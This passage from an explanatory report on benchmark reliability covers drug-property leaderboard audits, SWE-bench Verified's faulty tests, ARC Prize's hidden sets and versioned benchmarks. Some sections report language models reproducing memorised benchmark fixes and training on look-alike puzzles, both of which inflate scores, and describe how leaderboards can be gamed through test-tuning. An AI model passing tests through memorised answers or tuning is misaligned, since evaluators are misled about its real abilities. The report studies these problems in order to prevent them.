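Pooling questions from several benchmarks can also overstate how similar models' mistakes are. Yang and Chen compared five versions of one small language model on two benchmarks, MMLU with 14,042 questions and GSM8K with 1,319. The correlation between versions was 0.90 across the pooled questions, but only 0.46 between their average scores on the leaderboard. The leaderboard gives each benchmark equal weight, so most of the random variation in the average comes from GSM8K, which is smaller and on which the versions differed more. The correlation between average scores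 rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated whole MMLU subjects, rather than single questions, as the unit of random variation. Shared mistakes may therefore protect a leaderboard that averages several benchmarks much less than they protect a single large test set such as ImageNet.

### Drug-property leaderboards with public test answers

Therapeutics Data Commons (TDC) runs 22 leaderboards for models that predict a drug candidate's absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity (ADMET). Each leaderboard has one fixed split, with 20% of the compounds in the test set, and anyone can download the test answers.

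Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026), in *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, examined the top three entries on every leaderboard, ten different models in total. Using only public files and instructions, they tried to run each model, then looked for test data in its training data, checked how its developers had tuned it, and recalculated its scores. They dropped any model that failed a stage.

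| Result | Models | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
| Could not run | CFA, ADMETrix, SimGCN, ZairaChem | Broken links to the code, or incompatible software |
| Test molecules in earlier training | MiniMol | Incomplete removal of test molecules |
| Tuning on part of the test set | GradientBoost, XGBoost | A faulty data split |
| Passed | CaliciBoost, MapLight, MapLight + GNN | Scores close to those reported |

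Only three of the ten models passed, but the other seven did not necessarily have inflated scores. Four of them would not run, and Koleiev and colleagues chose not to ask the developers for help because they wanted to know what an ordinary user could achieve. Those four may be as good as their developers reported.

MiniMol, which ranked first on seven leaderboards, is a harder case. Its developers first trained it on about six million molecules, after removing any they found in the TDC test sets. They matched molecules by a standard text notation, which can differ between two records of the same compound. Danazol, for example, stayed in the training data because its record there did not specify its three-dimensional arrangement, while the TDC record did. But this training used other kinds of measurement, such as gene activity and quantum-chemical properties, so a shared molecule did not necessarily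 reveal the test answer. The audit does not estimate how much the overlap raised MiniMol's scores.

The developer's code for GradientBoost and XGBoost called a function that reshuffled the complete dataset before tuning, so some test compounds ended up in the validation data. After Koleiev and colleagues corrected this, GradientBoost fell from first to third on one leaderboard, and XGBoost fell from second to eighth on another. This appears to be a programming mistake, which shows that people can tune on a public test set without intending to.

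### Test-tuning one model on purpose

Koleiev and colleagues then chose the input features and hyperparameters for their own models twice, once legitimately, by cross-validation on the training data, and once using the test data. The cross-validated models reached the top three on two of the 22 leaderboards, while the test-tuned models did so on ten, including five first places.

The table shows some of the results, with dataset sizes from *A Systematic Evaluation of Co-folding Model Representations for Small-Molecule Learning* (2026). AUPRC measures how well a model picks out positive cases, on a scale from 0 to 1.

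| Property to predict | Compounds | Measure | Honest score | Test-tuned score | Honest rank | Test-tuned rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the enzyme CYP2D6 breaks the drug down | 667 | AUPRC | 0.684 | 0.757 | 10 | 1 |
| Speed of removal by liver extracts | 1,102 | Rank correlation | 0.554 | 0.631 | 14 | 1 |
| Passage through a layer of gut cells | 906 | Average error | 0.288 | 0.269 | 7 | 2 |
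| Share of an oral dose that reaches the blood | 640 | AUC | 0.674 | 0.715 | 21 | 21 |
| Solubility in fat compared with water | 4,200 | Average error | 0.511 | 0.511 | 5 | 5 |
| Whether the drug blocks the enzyme CYP2C9 | 12,092 | AUPRC | 0.792 | 0.792 | 5 | 5 |

The largest gains were on small datasets, where the test set may have only about 130 compounds. On the three largest datasets, with over 12,000 compounds each, test-tuning changed the score by less than 0.01. This pattern fits the results of Fregonara and colleagues. Koleiev and colleagues also test-tuned only their own models, which was the condition that changed rankings most in that earlier experiment.

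Some of the ranks are doubtful. On the leaderboard for drugs that block CYP2D6, for example, the test-tuned model has a lower score than the honest one but a better rank. Most of the audit's authors work at Receptor.AI, a company that develops such models, and they present their honest models as an example of good practice. Still, the test-tuned models reached the top places, which is strong evidence that the small leaderboards are easy to manipulate.

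The audit provides much less evidence that the current leaders got there by tuning on test data. MapLight reached the top three on 17 leaderboards, more than the deliberately test-tuned models did, and it uses the same input features on all 22. When Koleiev and colleagues reran it, nearly all its scores changed by less than 0.01. The main exception was the leaderboard on oral doses, where the score and rank of both MapLight models dropped sharply. TDC does not number its data releases, so nobody can tell whether the data had changed.

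Even when nobody has gamed the leaderboard, a ranking based on a single small split may be mostly luck. *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET* (Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt, 2026) compared 11 methods on the same 22 datasets, dividing the compounds in ten different ways and averaging 250 scores for each method on each dataset. Using only one test fold, about a fifth of the compounds, gave the same overall leader in just 37.2% of cases. Several methods were nearly equal, so many of these changes in leader were between methods with similar scores. But a TDC leaderboard also has only one test split, so readers cannot tell from it which leads might disappear on another split.

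Chemistry World's *Benchmark flaws may be distorting AI drug-discovery leaderboards* reports that an audit of 51 drug-discovery datasets found conflicting labels and overlaps between training and test data, and that these flaws can change which method looks best.

### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, draws its tasks from real bug reports in 12 public Python projects. An AI system receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must change the code to pass a set of hidden tests. Some tests check the fix, and others check that everything else still works.

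In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks chosen from 1,699 candidates. Three experts had reviewed each candidate to weed out unclear descriptions and unfair tests. Companies soon used the benchmark to advertise new models. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

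To check the tests, OpenAI picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks:

- About 49 had tests that were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentions.
- About 26 had tests that were too wide and checked for things the description did not ask for. One description covered a single bug, but the tests covered three.
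- About seven had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because they were hard for o3. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500, and the 362 tasks OpenAI did not audit may contain more. If nobody could fairly solve those 82, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the preceding six months, which left little room for real progress.

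Faulty tests lower the score of a model that solves the task as described, but a model that has memorized the original fix can still pass. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the project had added this setting in a later version. If all 31 successes came from memorization, they added 6.2 points to its score. Memorization may also have helped with ordinary tasks, so the total effect could be larger.

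OpenAI then had GPT-5 probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorised material. GPT-5 was given each task's description, fix and tests, and had 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce what it had memorised. A further model graded the answers, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its prompts. All three models reproduced details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 reconstructed a fix from a fragment of the bug report, Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini recited a task's description and fix from its identification number alone.

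This is convincing evidence that all three had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model had memorized or how much this raised its score, so we can't tell from the announcement whether contamination changed the ranking, as the uneven drops on GSM1k suggested it did for some models in school mathematics. OpenAI also concluded that further gains no longer reflected meaningful improvement in software development. This is probably true near the top of the score range, where many of the remaining tasks are faulty, but the audit gives no reason to doubt most of the earlier progress.

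### The replacement had faults too

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. When OpenAI probed models for contamination, it had found fewer and milder signs on SWE-bench Pro, and no model could recite a complete fix. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later audited this benchmark too and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

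An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter passed.

A model can score 80.3% on such a benchmark because some broken tasks can still be passed. Even by the lower count, the best model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes, which raises scores, while others have tests that are too strict, which lowers them. The overall effect on the score is therefore unclear, and two models with the same score may differ in how many tasks they really solved.

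### Different faults need different remedies

Each of these leaderboards had a different main problem, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another:

| Fault | Publish every attempt | Keep the test answers secret | Write new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective reporting, as on Arena | Helps: readers can allow for the number of attempts | Does not help: the company still picks its best score | Helps with luck, if only new results count |
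| Test-tuning, as in the ADMET experiment | Helps a little: private trials stay invisible | Helps a lot, though each returned score reveals something | Helps until developers tune on the new questions |
| Contamination, as on SWE-bench Verified | Does not help | Helps only if the answers have never been public | Helps until the new questions leak |
| Faulty tests | Does not help | Makes the faults harder for outsiders to find | Helps only if someone checks the new tests |

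Arena already had new questions every day, but companies still chose among private variants. Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish every score permanently and set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time. Neither measure would have prevented the contamination on SWE-bench Verified.

Koleiev and colleagues recommend hidden test sets for the ADMET leaderboards, with developers submitting working models instead of results. This would have prevented the faulty split in GradientBoost and XGBoost and kept broken software off the leaderboard. But hiding the test data would also stop outsiders from finding some errors. They needed to read the test data to check the ADMET entries for test molecules, and OpenAI's engineers needed to read it to find the function name that no description mentioned.

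## Hidden test data and limited feedback

The auditors of the drug-property leaderboards recommended hidden test sets. Organisers can withhold the answers, the questions or both, and they can also limit what competitors learn from their scores. Each measure prevents some ways of inflating a score but not others.

### What organisers can hide

Withholding only the labels is the oldest approach. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* describes how PASCAL VOC, an early object-recognition contest, set a pattern that ImageNet's contest later followed. The PASCAL VOC organisers gave out labelled training images, then test images without labels, and published the missing labels after the deadline. Once published, the labels could end up in a later model's training data. Competitors can also label the test images by hand before the deadline.

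Withholding the questions as well removes that option. The strictest version is the "golden sample" described in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, a test example that an independent body holds, uses only for evaluation and never releases. Cruz and Aji have proposed a less strict version, the "sealed exam". Developers submit finished systems before anyone outside sees the questions. One independent body runs all the systems in the same way, then publishes the questions and its code. Outsiders can then check the results, but the organiser has to write a new exam each time.

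Organisers can also keep back a final test set and score entries on it only once, as Kaggle does with its private leaderboard. Competitors do not see those scores until it is too late to change their entries.

Finally, competitors can submit programs for the organiser to run on its own machine. The questions then stay secret only if the program cannot send them elsewhere. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs contests and leaderboards on abstract visual puzzles, lets some submissions call outside services such as commercial language models. Its staff check the code first, and they leave web search off when testing models because a search could leak the puzzles.

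### What organisers can reveal

Submission caps slow down adaptive overfitting, but the worst-case error falls less than proportionally. When a platform reports exact scores, this error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so allowing a tenth as many reduces it only by a factor of about three.

Submission caps also depend on organisers knowing who is submitting. ToothFairy2, a contest on marking structures in three-dimensional dental scans, counted only each team's latest submission. Its organisers later found several accounts with identical scores across many test cases, which is implausible for independently trained models. The account holders did not respond to questions, so the organisers removed the duplicates. A team that varied its entries slightly would have been harder to catch.

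Rounding the scores offers even weaker protection. On 100 yes/no questions, Blum and Hardt's attack works even if the scores are accurate only to within ten percentage points.

Delaying the results cuts off feedback until they are released. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* recommends a private leaderboard during a contest, though mainly because strong early scores may discourage newcomers. Teams that can still see their own scores can adapt to them. ARC Prize introduced a different kind of delay in 2025, requiring teams to share their solutions before seeing their final scores. A team therefore cannot base its decision to share a method on how well the method scored.

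Publishing only clear improvements, as the Ladder does, gives a much stronger guarantee. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* also sets a threshold, offering to reimburse the costs of verifying a result only if it beats the record by at least 1%. But on 100 tasks, one more correct answer would be enough, so the rule limits spending more than it filters out lucky results.

| Measure | Contamination | Adaptive overfitting | Selective reporting |
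|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold labels | Prevents leaked answers while they stay secret | Slows it, but scores reveal information about the labels | Does not stop it |
| Withhold questions too | Prevents leaks of both while they stay secret | Slows it further, since competitors cannot tailor answers to questions | Does not stop it |
| Score a final set once | Helps only if that set is secret | Prevents it on that set | Helps if entries are fixed in advance and every score is public |
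| Run code on the organiser's machine | Helps if the code cannot send data out | Does not stop it if scores go back | Helps if the organiser publishes every run |
| Cap submissions | Does not stop it | Slows it | Limits the number of scores to choose from |
| Round scores | Does not stop it | Slows it a little | Does not stop it |
| Delay results | Does not stop it | Prevents it until the release | Helps if competitors must commit to publishing first |
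| Publish only clear improvements | Does not stop it | Limits it strongly | Hides failed attempts from readers |

Selective reporting is the hardest of the three to prevent by hiding test data, because a company can still choose which model and settings to publicise. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on hidden ARC tasks with a moderate computing budget and 88% with a much larger one. The publicly available o3-medium scored 53%. These scores may all be correct, but a reader who saw only the 88% would expect too much of the released model.

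ARC Prize's testing policy partly addresses this problem. The organisation publishes results within 30 days of a model's public release, or within 30 days of the test if the model is already public, and sponsors cannot delay publication. The policy sets no deadline for publishing results on a variant that a company tests but never releases.

### How much 10,000 scores can reveal

ARC Prize's first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, dates from 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Official scores came from 100 private tasks. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, the organisers acknowledged that by 2024 they had reported about 10,000 scores on those tasks, which created a non-trivial risk of overfitting.

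If each of the 100 tasks is marked right or wrong, there are 101 possible scores, from 0 to 100, so one score can reveal at most log₂(101), or about 6.7, bits of information. The answers to 100 yes/no questions contain up to 100 bits, so even a perfect strategy would need at least 16 scores to be sure of recovering them all. The 10,000 scores could in principle carry more than 600 times as much information as those answers.

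This feedback also makes later scores less reliable. If the server can reply to the first submission in *r* ways, a competitor's plan contains *r* possible second models, and the bound for models fixed in advance covers them all. With 95% confidence, the second model's score is accurate to within √( ln(40*r*) / 200 ):

| Reply to the first submission | Possible replies | Most it can reveal | Margin for the second model |
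|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 bits | 13.6 points |
| Whether it passed a set score | 2 | 1 bit | 14.8 points |
| Score rounded to the nearest ten points | 11 | 3.5 bits | 17.4 points |
| Exact score | 101 | 6.7 bits | 20.4 points |

After ten exact scores, the margin of error for the next model is 50 points, compared with 23 points after ten yes/no replies. The guarantee is poor even with no feedback, because the test has only 100 tasks.

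In practice, ARC scores reveal much less than these limits allow. The answer to a task is a whole grid, and a 10 by 10 grid with ten colours can be filled in 10¹⁰⁰ ways. A random guess will almost certainly be wrong, so it reveals almost nothing about the answer. Competitors also could not see the private tasks, so they could not prepare answers to them.

Selection bias was probably the greater danger. The prize-winning entry in the 2024 contest scored 53.5% on the private tasks. A score near 50% on 100 tasks has a standard error of five points. Among 10,000 equally good systems with independent mistakes, the best score would be about 19 points too high on average. If every pair of systems were both right or both wrong on 90% of tasks, the best score would still be nearly nine points too high. The real bias was probably smaller, since most entries were not good enough to compete for first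 place.

### What ARC Prize changed

ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize released in 2025, has two hidden sets of 120 tasks each. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that the semi-private set determines the standings during the contest and the private set determines the final result. The private set gave no feedback during the contest, but the organisers did not reduce the total amount of feedback. Teams made 15,154 entries in about seven months, so the semi-private set may have returned more scores in one contest than the old private set had in several years.

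ARC Prize calls the first set semi-private because it also uses the set to test commercial models, which means sending the tasks to the companies' servers. It requires those companies not to keep the data and tells them not to use its tests to improve their models. It also releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

It also compares public and hidden scores, and accepts a new community result on ARC-AGI-2 only if the two are within three points of each other. Chance alone could often produce a larger gap. If the 120 semi-private tasks were a random draw, the score of a system with 50% accuracy would have a standard error of 4.6 points, so the system would fail the check about half the time even if its public score were exactly 50%. The organisers matched the difficulty of the two sets, which should reduce the noise by an unknown amount.

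The hidden sets help readers only if researchers report scores on them. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that scores typically fell by 10–20% from public to private tasks, but only 13 of 66 papers reported both scores. Overfitting may not explain the whole fall, because the public tasks in ARC-AGI-1 are easier than the semi-private ones, according to ARC Prize.

By January 2026, the organisers believed that leading models had overfitted ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 despite the hidden tasks. Chollet and colleagues argue that when the public and private tasks are very similar, a model trained on enough public material can do well without the general reasoning the benchmark is meant to test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could train such a model. The model generates new puzzles of the same kind, solves them and checks the solutions, and the developer then trains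 it on the successful reasoning, perhaps over millions of puzzles.

Their evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC files represent colours as numbers, and the model correctly matched green to 3 and magenta to 6, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. This strongly suggests that the model had trained on ARC material, but because much of that material is public, the result does not show that any private task had leaked. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure how much the training raised scores.

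This problem is different from adaptive overfitting. A model that has practised on millions of similar puzzles should score equally well on a new private set of the same kind. The training matters to ARC Prize because it wants to measure how systems cope with unfamiliar problems.

ARC-AGI-3 therefore uses a different format, small interactive games with no instructions, and its hidden games share few mechanics with the public ones. A system must discover both the rules and the goal of each game. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones.

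A trial during development shows why the organisers wanted this difference. They hired researchers to build harnesses (software that manages how a model interacts with a task) with three public games in mind. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one in a variant of one public game, but it scored 0% both ways in another game. ARC Prize now leaves public-game scores off its official leaderboard. It has also shown that a program can score 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

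If the hidden games differ from the public ones, a gap between public and hidden scores may be due to distribution shift rather than overfitting. ARC Prize's own documents conflict on the direction of this shift. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while the organisation's later testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones and allows a 15-point difference between the two scores. Outsiders cannot check which is right because they cannot play the hidden games.

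### Do private benchmarks last longer?

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested whether private benchmarks stay useful for longer than public ones, as might be expected if secrecy prevented every kind of inflation. They studied 60 text benchmarks for language models, chosen mainly from those that major developers often report. They define a benchmark as saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable.

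Their saturation index compares the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth-best, *s*₅:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−*R*²)

The index is 1 when the five leaders are level and falls towards 0 as they spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7, which it was for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Public and private benchmarks had similar values, with no statistically significant difference. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated, although the simple trend with age was not statistically significant.

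The study's comparison of public and private benchmarks is weak evidence because only four of the 60 were private. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of saturated private benchmarks would run from about 7% to 93%. The study also measures how saturated each benchmark is at one point in time, not how quickly it became saturated.

The share of benchmarks that count as saturated also depends on an unusual way of calculating the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test with *n* questions as if it had only √*n*. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the five best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index is 0.92. With the ordinary standard error it would be 0.14, which counts as low. Only 18.3% of the 60 benchmarks stay in the same category under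 the ordinary formula, although the order of the benchmarks changes little.

Saturation does not measure overfitting, which is a larger problem for any conclusion about secrecy. Five models that have mastered a subject will all score near 100%, whether the test is public or private. Overfitting can also make a benchmark look less saturated. Suppose five models all have a true accuracy of 70% and score exactly that on 1,000 questions, which gives an index of 1. If one of them has memorised half the answers, its score rises to 85% and the index falls to about 0.12.

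The index also does not measure whether scores are near a ceiling, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues regard this as stagnation, in which the top models score about the same but may still have much room to improve.

The study recommends that benchmark designers not rely on private test sets alone to keep a benchmark useful. This is sensible because a hidden test can become too easy, but the study does not show that hiding data fails to prevent overfitting. To test that, researchers would have to compare scores on a heavily used hidden set with scores on new questions from the same source.

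The winning score on ARC-AGI-2's private test set was 24.03% in 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% the following year and that the best reached 91.25%. Repeated feedback is unlikely to explain a rise of 67 points on tasks that competitors could not see. If more teams reach that level, the benchmark will be saturated, mainly because systems have become much better at this kind of puzzle.

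### What outsiders lose

Errors in hidden test data are hard to correct. When only the organiser can see the questions, a wrong label may go unnoticed for years, and a competitor who suspects one has no way to prove it.

Researchers also lose the benefits of stored predictions. An organiser cannot safely release predictions on hidden questions, because the predictions of a model with 90% accuracy would give others an answer key that is 90% correct. As a compromise, ARC Prize publishes models' answers and individual task scores for its public tasks.

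The organiser also decides how to run the test, and its choices can change the results. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that the official harness had lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. OpenAI enabled two settings that let the model keep its earlier reasoning between moves and condense a long history when necessary. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level after the first, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

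OpenAI's objection is reasonable, because memory is useful for many tasks and is not a trick for solving ARC games. But using the same simple harness for every company makes comparisons easier. ARC Prize may now report results with both a standard harness and one that uses the company's own memory features, labeled separately. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% with the second kind of harness. ARC Prize publishes its testing code, so outsiders can examine these choices, but they cannot rerun the hidden games.

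### Who could see FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult, original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies and tests AI models. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 but did not reveal OpenAI's involvement until shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew wider attention to the funding.

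According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and has the questions and solutions to all but 50 of them. Epoch AI was still preparing those 50 when it published the statement, and OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Epoch AI can test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI therefore had access to most of a benchmark that was hidden from the public and from its competitors.

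Epoch AI admitted that it had not been clear enough. Its contract required OpenAI's permission to make the company's role public, but did not stop Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying for them, which many did not know. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part.

Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu said in the LessWrong discussion that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems. OpenAI went further, saying it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. The difference matters because a company could keep a promise not to train on the problems and still use its scores on them to choose between versions of a model, which would be test-tuning.

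No public evidence contradicts OpenAI's statement, but outsiders cannot check it. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the 50 held-out problems (The Decoder, *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*).

The 50 problems provide a useful but imprecise check. For a model that solves a quarter of the problems, the difference between its scores on the 250 open to OpenAI and the 50 held out has a standard error of about 6.7 points, so an inflation of ten points could easily be mistaken for chance. OpenAI would also have the 50 questions, so it could pay mathematicians to solve them or train a model on similar problems, though there is no sign that it did either.

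In January 2026, Our World in Data still warned users of its FrontierMath figures that OpenAI had exclusive access to part of the benchmark. ARC Prize's stricter policy gives sponsors no privileged access to hidden tasks and bars staff and board members with an interest in a company from decisions about testing it. An outside academic panel reviews the policy but does not check each result.

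## Versioned and refreshed benchmarks

Organisers have to change a hidden test set if it leaks, becomes too easy or turns out to contain errors, but the change can make old and new scores incomparable. Versioned evaluation keeps scores comparable by tying each one to a numbered release whose data, split, metric and code never change. Refreshing replaces the questions, which makes scores harder to compare over time but means it no longer matters who has seen the old ones.

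### One name for several toxicity tests

In the Tox21 Data Challenge of 2014–2015, competitors predicted from a molecule's structure whether it would trigger each of 12 biological effects linked to toxicity. The organisers supplied 12,060 training compounds and 647 test compounds. Many test compounds had no close relative in the training data, which made the test hard. The final score was the average AUC across the 12 effects. DeepTox, which combined the predictions of many neural networks, won the contest and helped bring deep learning into drug discovery.

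Other benchmarks later absorbed the data under the same name. Ebner, Bartmann and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery*, traced what happened to it. MoleculeNet, a widely used collection of chemistry datasets, made three changes:

- It replaced the original split with three new ones.
- It cut the training set to 6,258 compounds and used a different test set of 783. (Part of the cut came from removing duplicates.)
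- It filled in missing laboratory results with zeros, along with a mask that told programs to ignore them.

Therapeutics Data Commons, which runs the drug-property leaderboards, then adopted MoleculeNet's version and appears to have dropped the mask. Its copy therefore labels a compound that nobody tested for an effect as not causing it.

In one of MoleculeNet's test sets, 23.9% of the results are missing. If the untested compounds were active as often as the tested ones, counting them all as inactive would lower an AUC of 0.850 to about 0.842. This error is small, but larger than the gap between some of the methods compared on this data. The new splits may matter more, because a random split puts close relatives of the test compounds back into the training data. Readers cannot tell from the name "Tox21" whether two papers' scores come from the same test data.

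### What the rebuilt leaderboard restored

Ebner and colleagues restored the original 647 test compounds and scoring rule on a Hugging Face leaderboard. A developer hosts a model online and submits a link, a description of the model, the full training code and a commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the code. The leaderboard sends the compounds to the model and calculates the score. It rejects entries with missing predictions, so developers cannot skip difficult molecules. An administrator checks that the training is reproducible before the score becomes official.

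Ebner and colleagues tested seven other methods and compared them with the winner's published score:

| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| DeepTox (original winner) | 0.846 |
| Self-normalising neural network (2017) | 0.844 |
| Random forest | 0.829 |
| XGBoost | 0.823 |
| Chemprop (neural network for molecular graphs) | 0.815 |
| GIN (neural network for molecular graphs) | 0.811 |
| TabPFN (pretrained model for tables) | 0.807 |
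| GPT-OSS 120B (language model with no training on the task) | 0.703 |

Ebner and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether toxicity prediction has made substantial progress in a decade. This is fair, but the table does not show that progress has stopped. They chose the methods themselves, so a better recent one may be missing. Günter Klambauer, a member of the team, also helped develop both of the top methods.

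The test set is also small, with about 40 active compounds for a typical effect and only about eight for one effect. The average AUC therefore has a standard error of at least 0.01, and the order of the leading methods could be partly luck. The leaderboard tests every method on the same compounds, but it cannot keep them secret because it sends them to servers that developers control.

### How often benchmarks reuse old data

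Altered copies of old tests may be common, because many new benchmarks start from existing ones. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 leading-conference papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Its results section reports that 42.6% of them (about 190) reused data from earlier benchmarks and that 38.2% used human exams and other existing sources. Its recommendations section instead gives 38.2% as the share that reused data from benchmarks or exams. The results section is more likely to be right, because the share that reused either source cannot be lower than the share that reused benchmarks.

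Most of these papers mixed old data with other material, and only 7.7% took all their questions from another benchmark. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. It counts how often people reuse data but doesn't measure how much this inflates scores.

Bean and colleagues recommend building new datasets where possible. Researchers who do reuse data should:

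- say which dataset they adapted, and describe its known strengths and weaknesses
- explain each change and why it improves the test
- report how models perform on both the old and the new version

The last point would have helped with Tox21, because running DeepTox on MoleculeNet's version would have shown how far the changes moved its score.

To prepare for contamination, they recommend checking whether source material is already in common training data, building leak tests into the benchmark and withholding some questions. They also suggest adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find the benchmark in their training data and remove it. Only 16% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so readers of the rest could not easily tell whether a difference between two versions was more than noise.

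### What a version record must hold

OpenML's fixed tasks already record the data, the split and the measure. A complete record for a modern benchmark needs more:

- **Data:** the release number, a way to check that the files are unchanged, and the treatment of missing or corrected labels
- **Split:** which examples are for training and which for testing
- **Metric:** the formula and the way it combines results from different tasks
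- **Scoring code:** its exact version, its time limits and how it extracts the answer from a model's output
- **Model:** its exact version, prompt, settings, tools and number of attempts
- **Changes:** what changed, when and why

A benchmark score can be ambiguous if it is reported without the exact set of problems or the averaging method. In LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, "release_v5" means all 880 problems collected up to January 2025, while "v5" means only the 167 added in that update. systems-analysis.ru's *LiveCodeBench*, a reference page on the benchmark, lists early results in which OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 88.3% of easy problems, 33.2% of medium ones and 4.2% of hard ones. Its overall score of 41.9% is the plain average of those three figures. Counting every problem equally would give about 46%, assuming the same mix of difficulties as in the full set of 511 problems at that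 time.

Scoring rules also change while a benchmark's name stays the same. In April 2026, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), ARC Prize began to compare systems with the median human on each level of a game instead of the second-best. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 1 to 1.15 times the human baseline. Both changes would tend to raise the score for the same play. The changelog also lists old and new version codes for individual games, so readers can find out which test produced a score.

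Continuously updated leaderboards also need records of their changes. On 26 October 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) announced that the image leaderboard now counts votes from a mode for AI agents. This change in the mix of votes could shift a model's rating.

### Audit trails

A version record can describe a bad test perfectly. SWE-bench Verified had a fixed set of tasks, and OpenAI still abandoned it. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, therefore proposes a stricter rule: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail, published with the score, would contain:

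- how people reviewed the tasks, and which ones they removed
- any requirements that the tests enforce but the task descriptions leave out
- what the organisers did to limit and detect leaks
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro does not meet this standard. The company did not publish its verdict on each task, so nobody else can recalculate the scores with the broken tasks removed. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. In its GPT-5.5 announcement, for example, OpenAI reported a score of 73.1% on an internal programming test without describing the tasks or giving any rival's score.

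The proposal is sensible, but the second score needs care. Auditors often start with tasks that models fail, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. Removing the faulty tasks they find will raise scores but leave in faulty tasks that models pass from memory, so auditors should also check a random sample. An audit trail is also harder to publish for a secret test set, because listing a test's hidden requirements gives part of it away.

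### LiveBench replaces its questions

An audit can tell readers that a test has leaked, but only new questions can restore it. LiveBench poses about 1,000 questions to language models, in mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and following instructions. White, Dooley and colleagues (2024), in *LiveBench*, took many of them from recent competitions, news articles, research abstracts and datasets, and used only questions whose answers a program can check. Their update plan has three rules:

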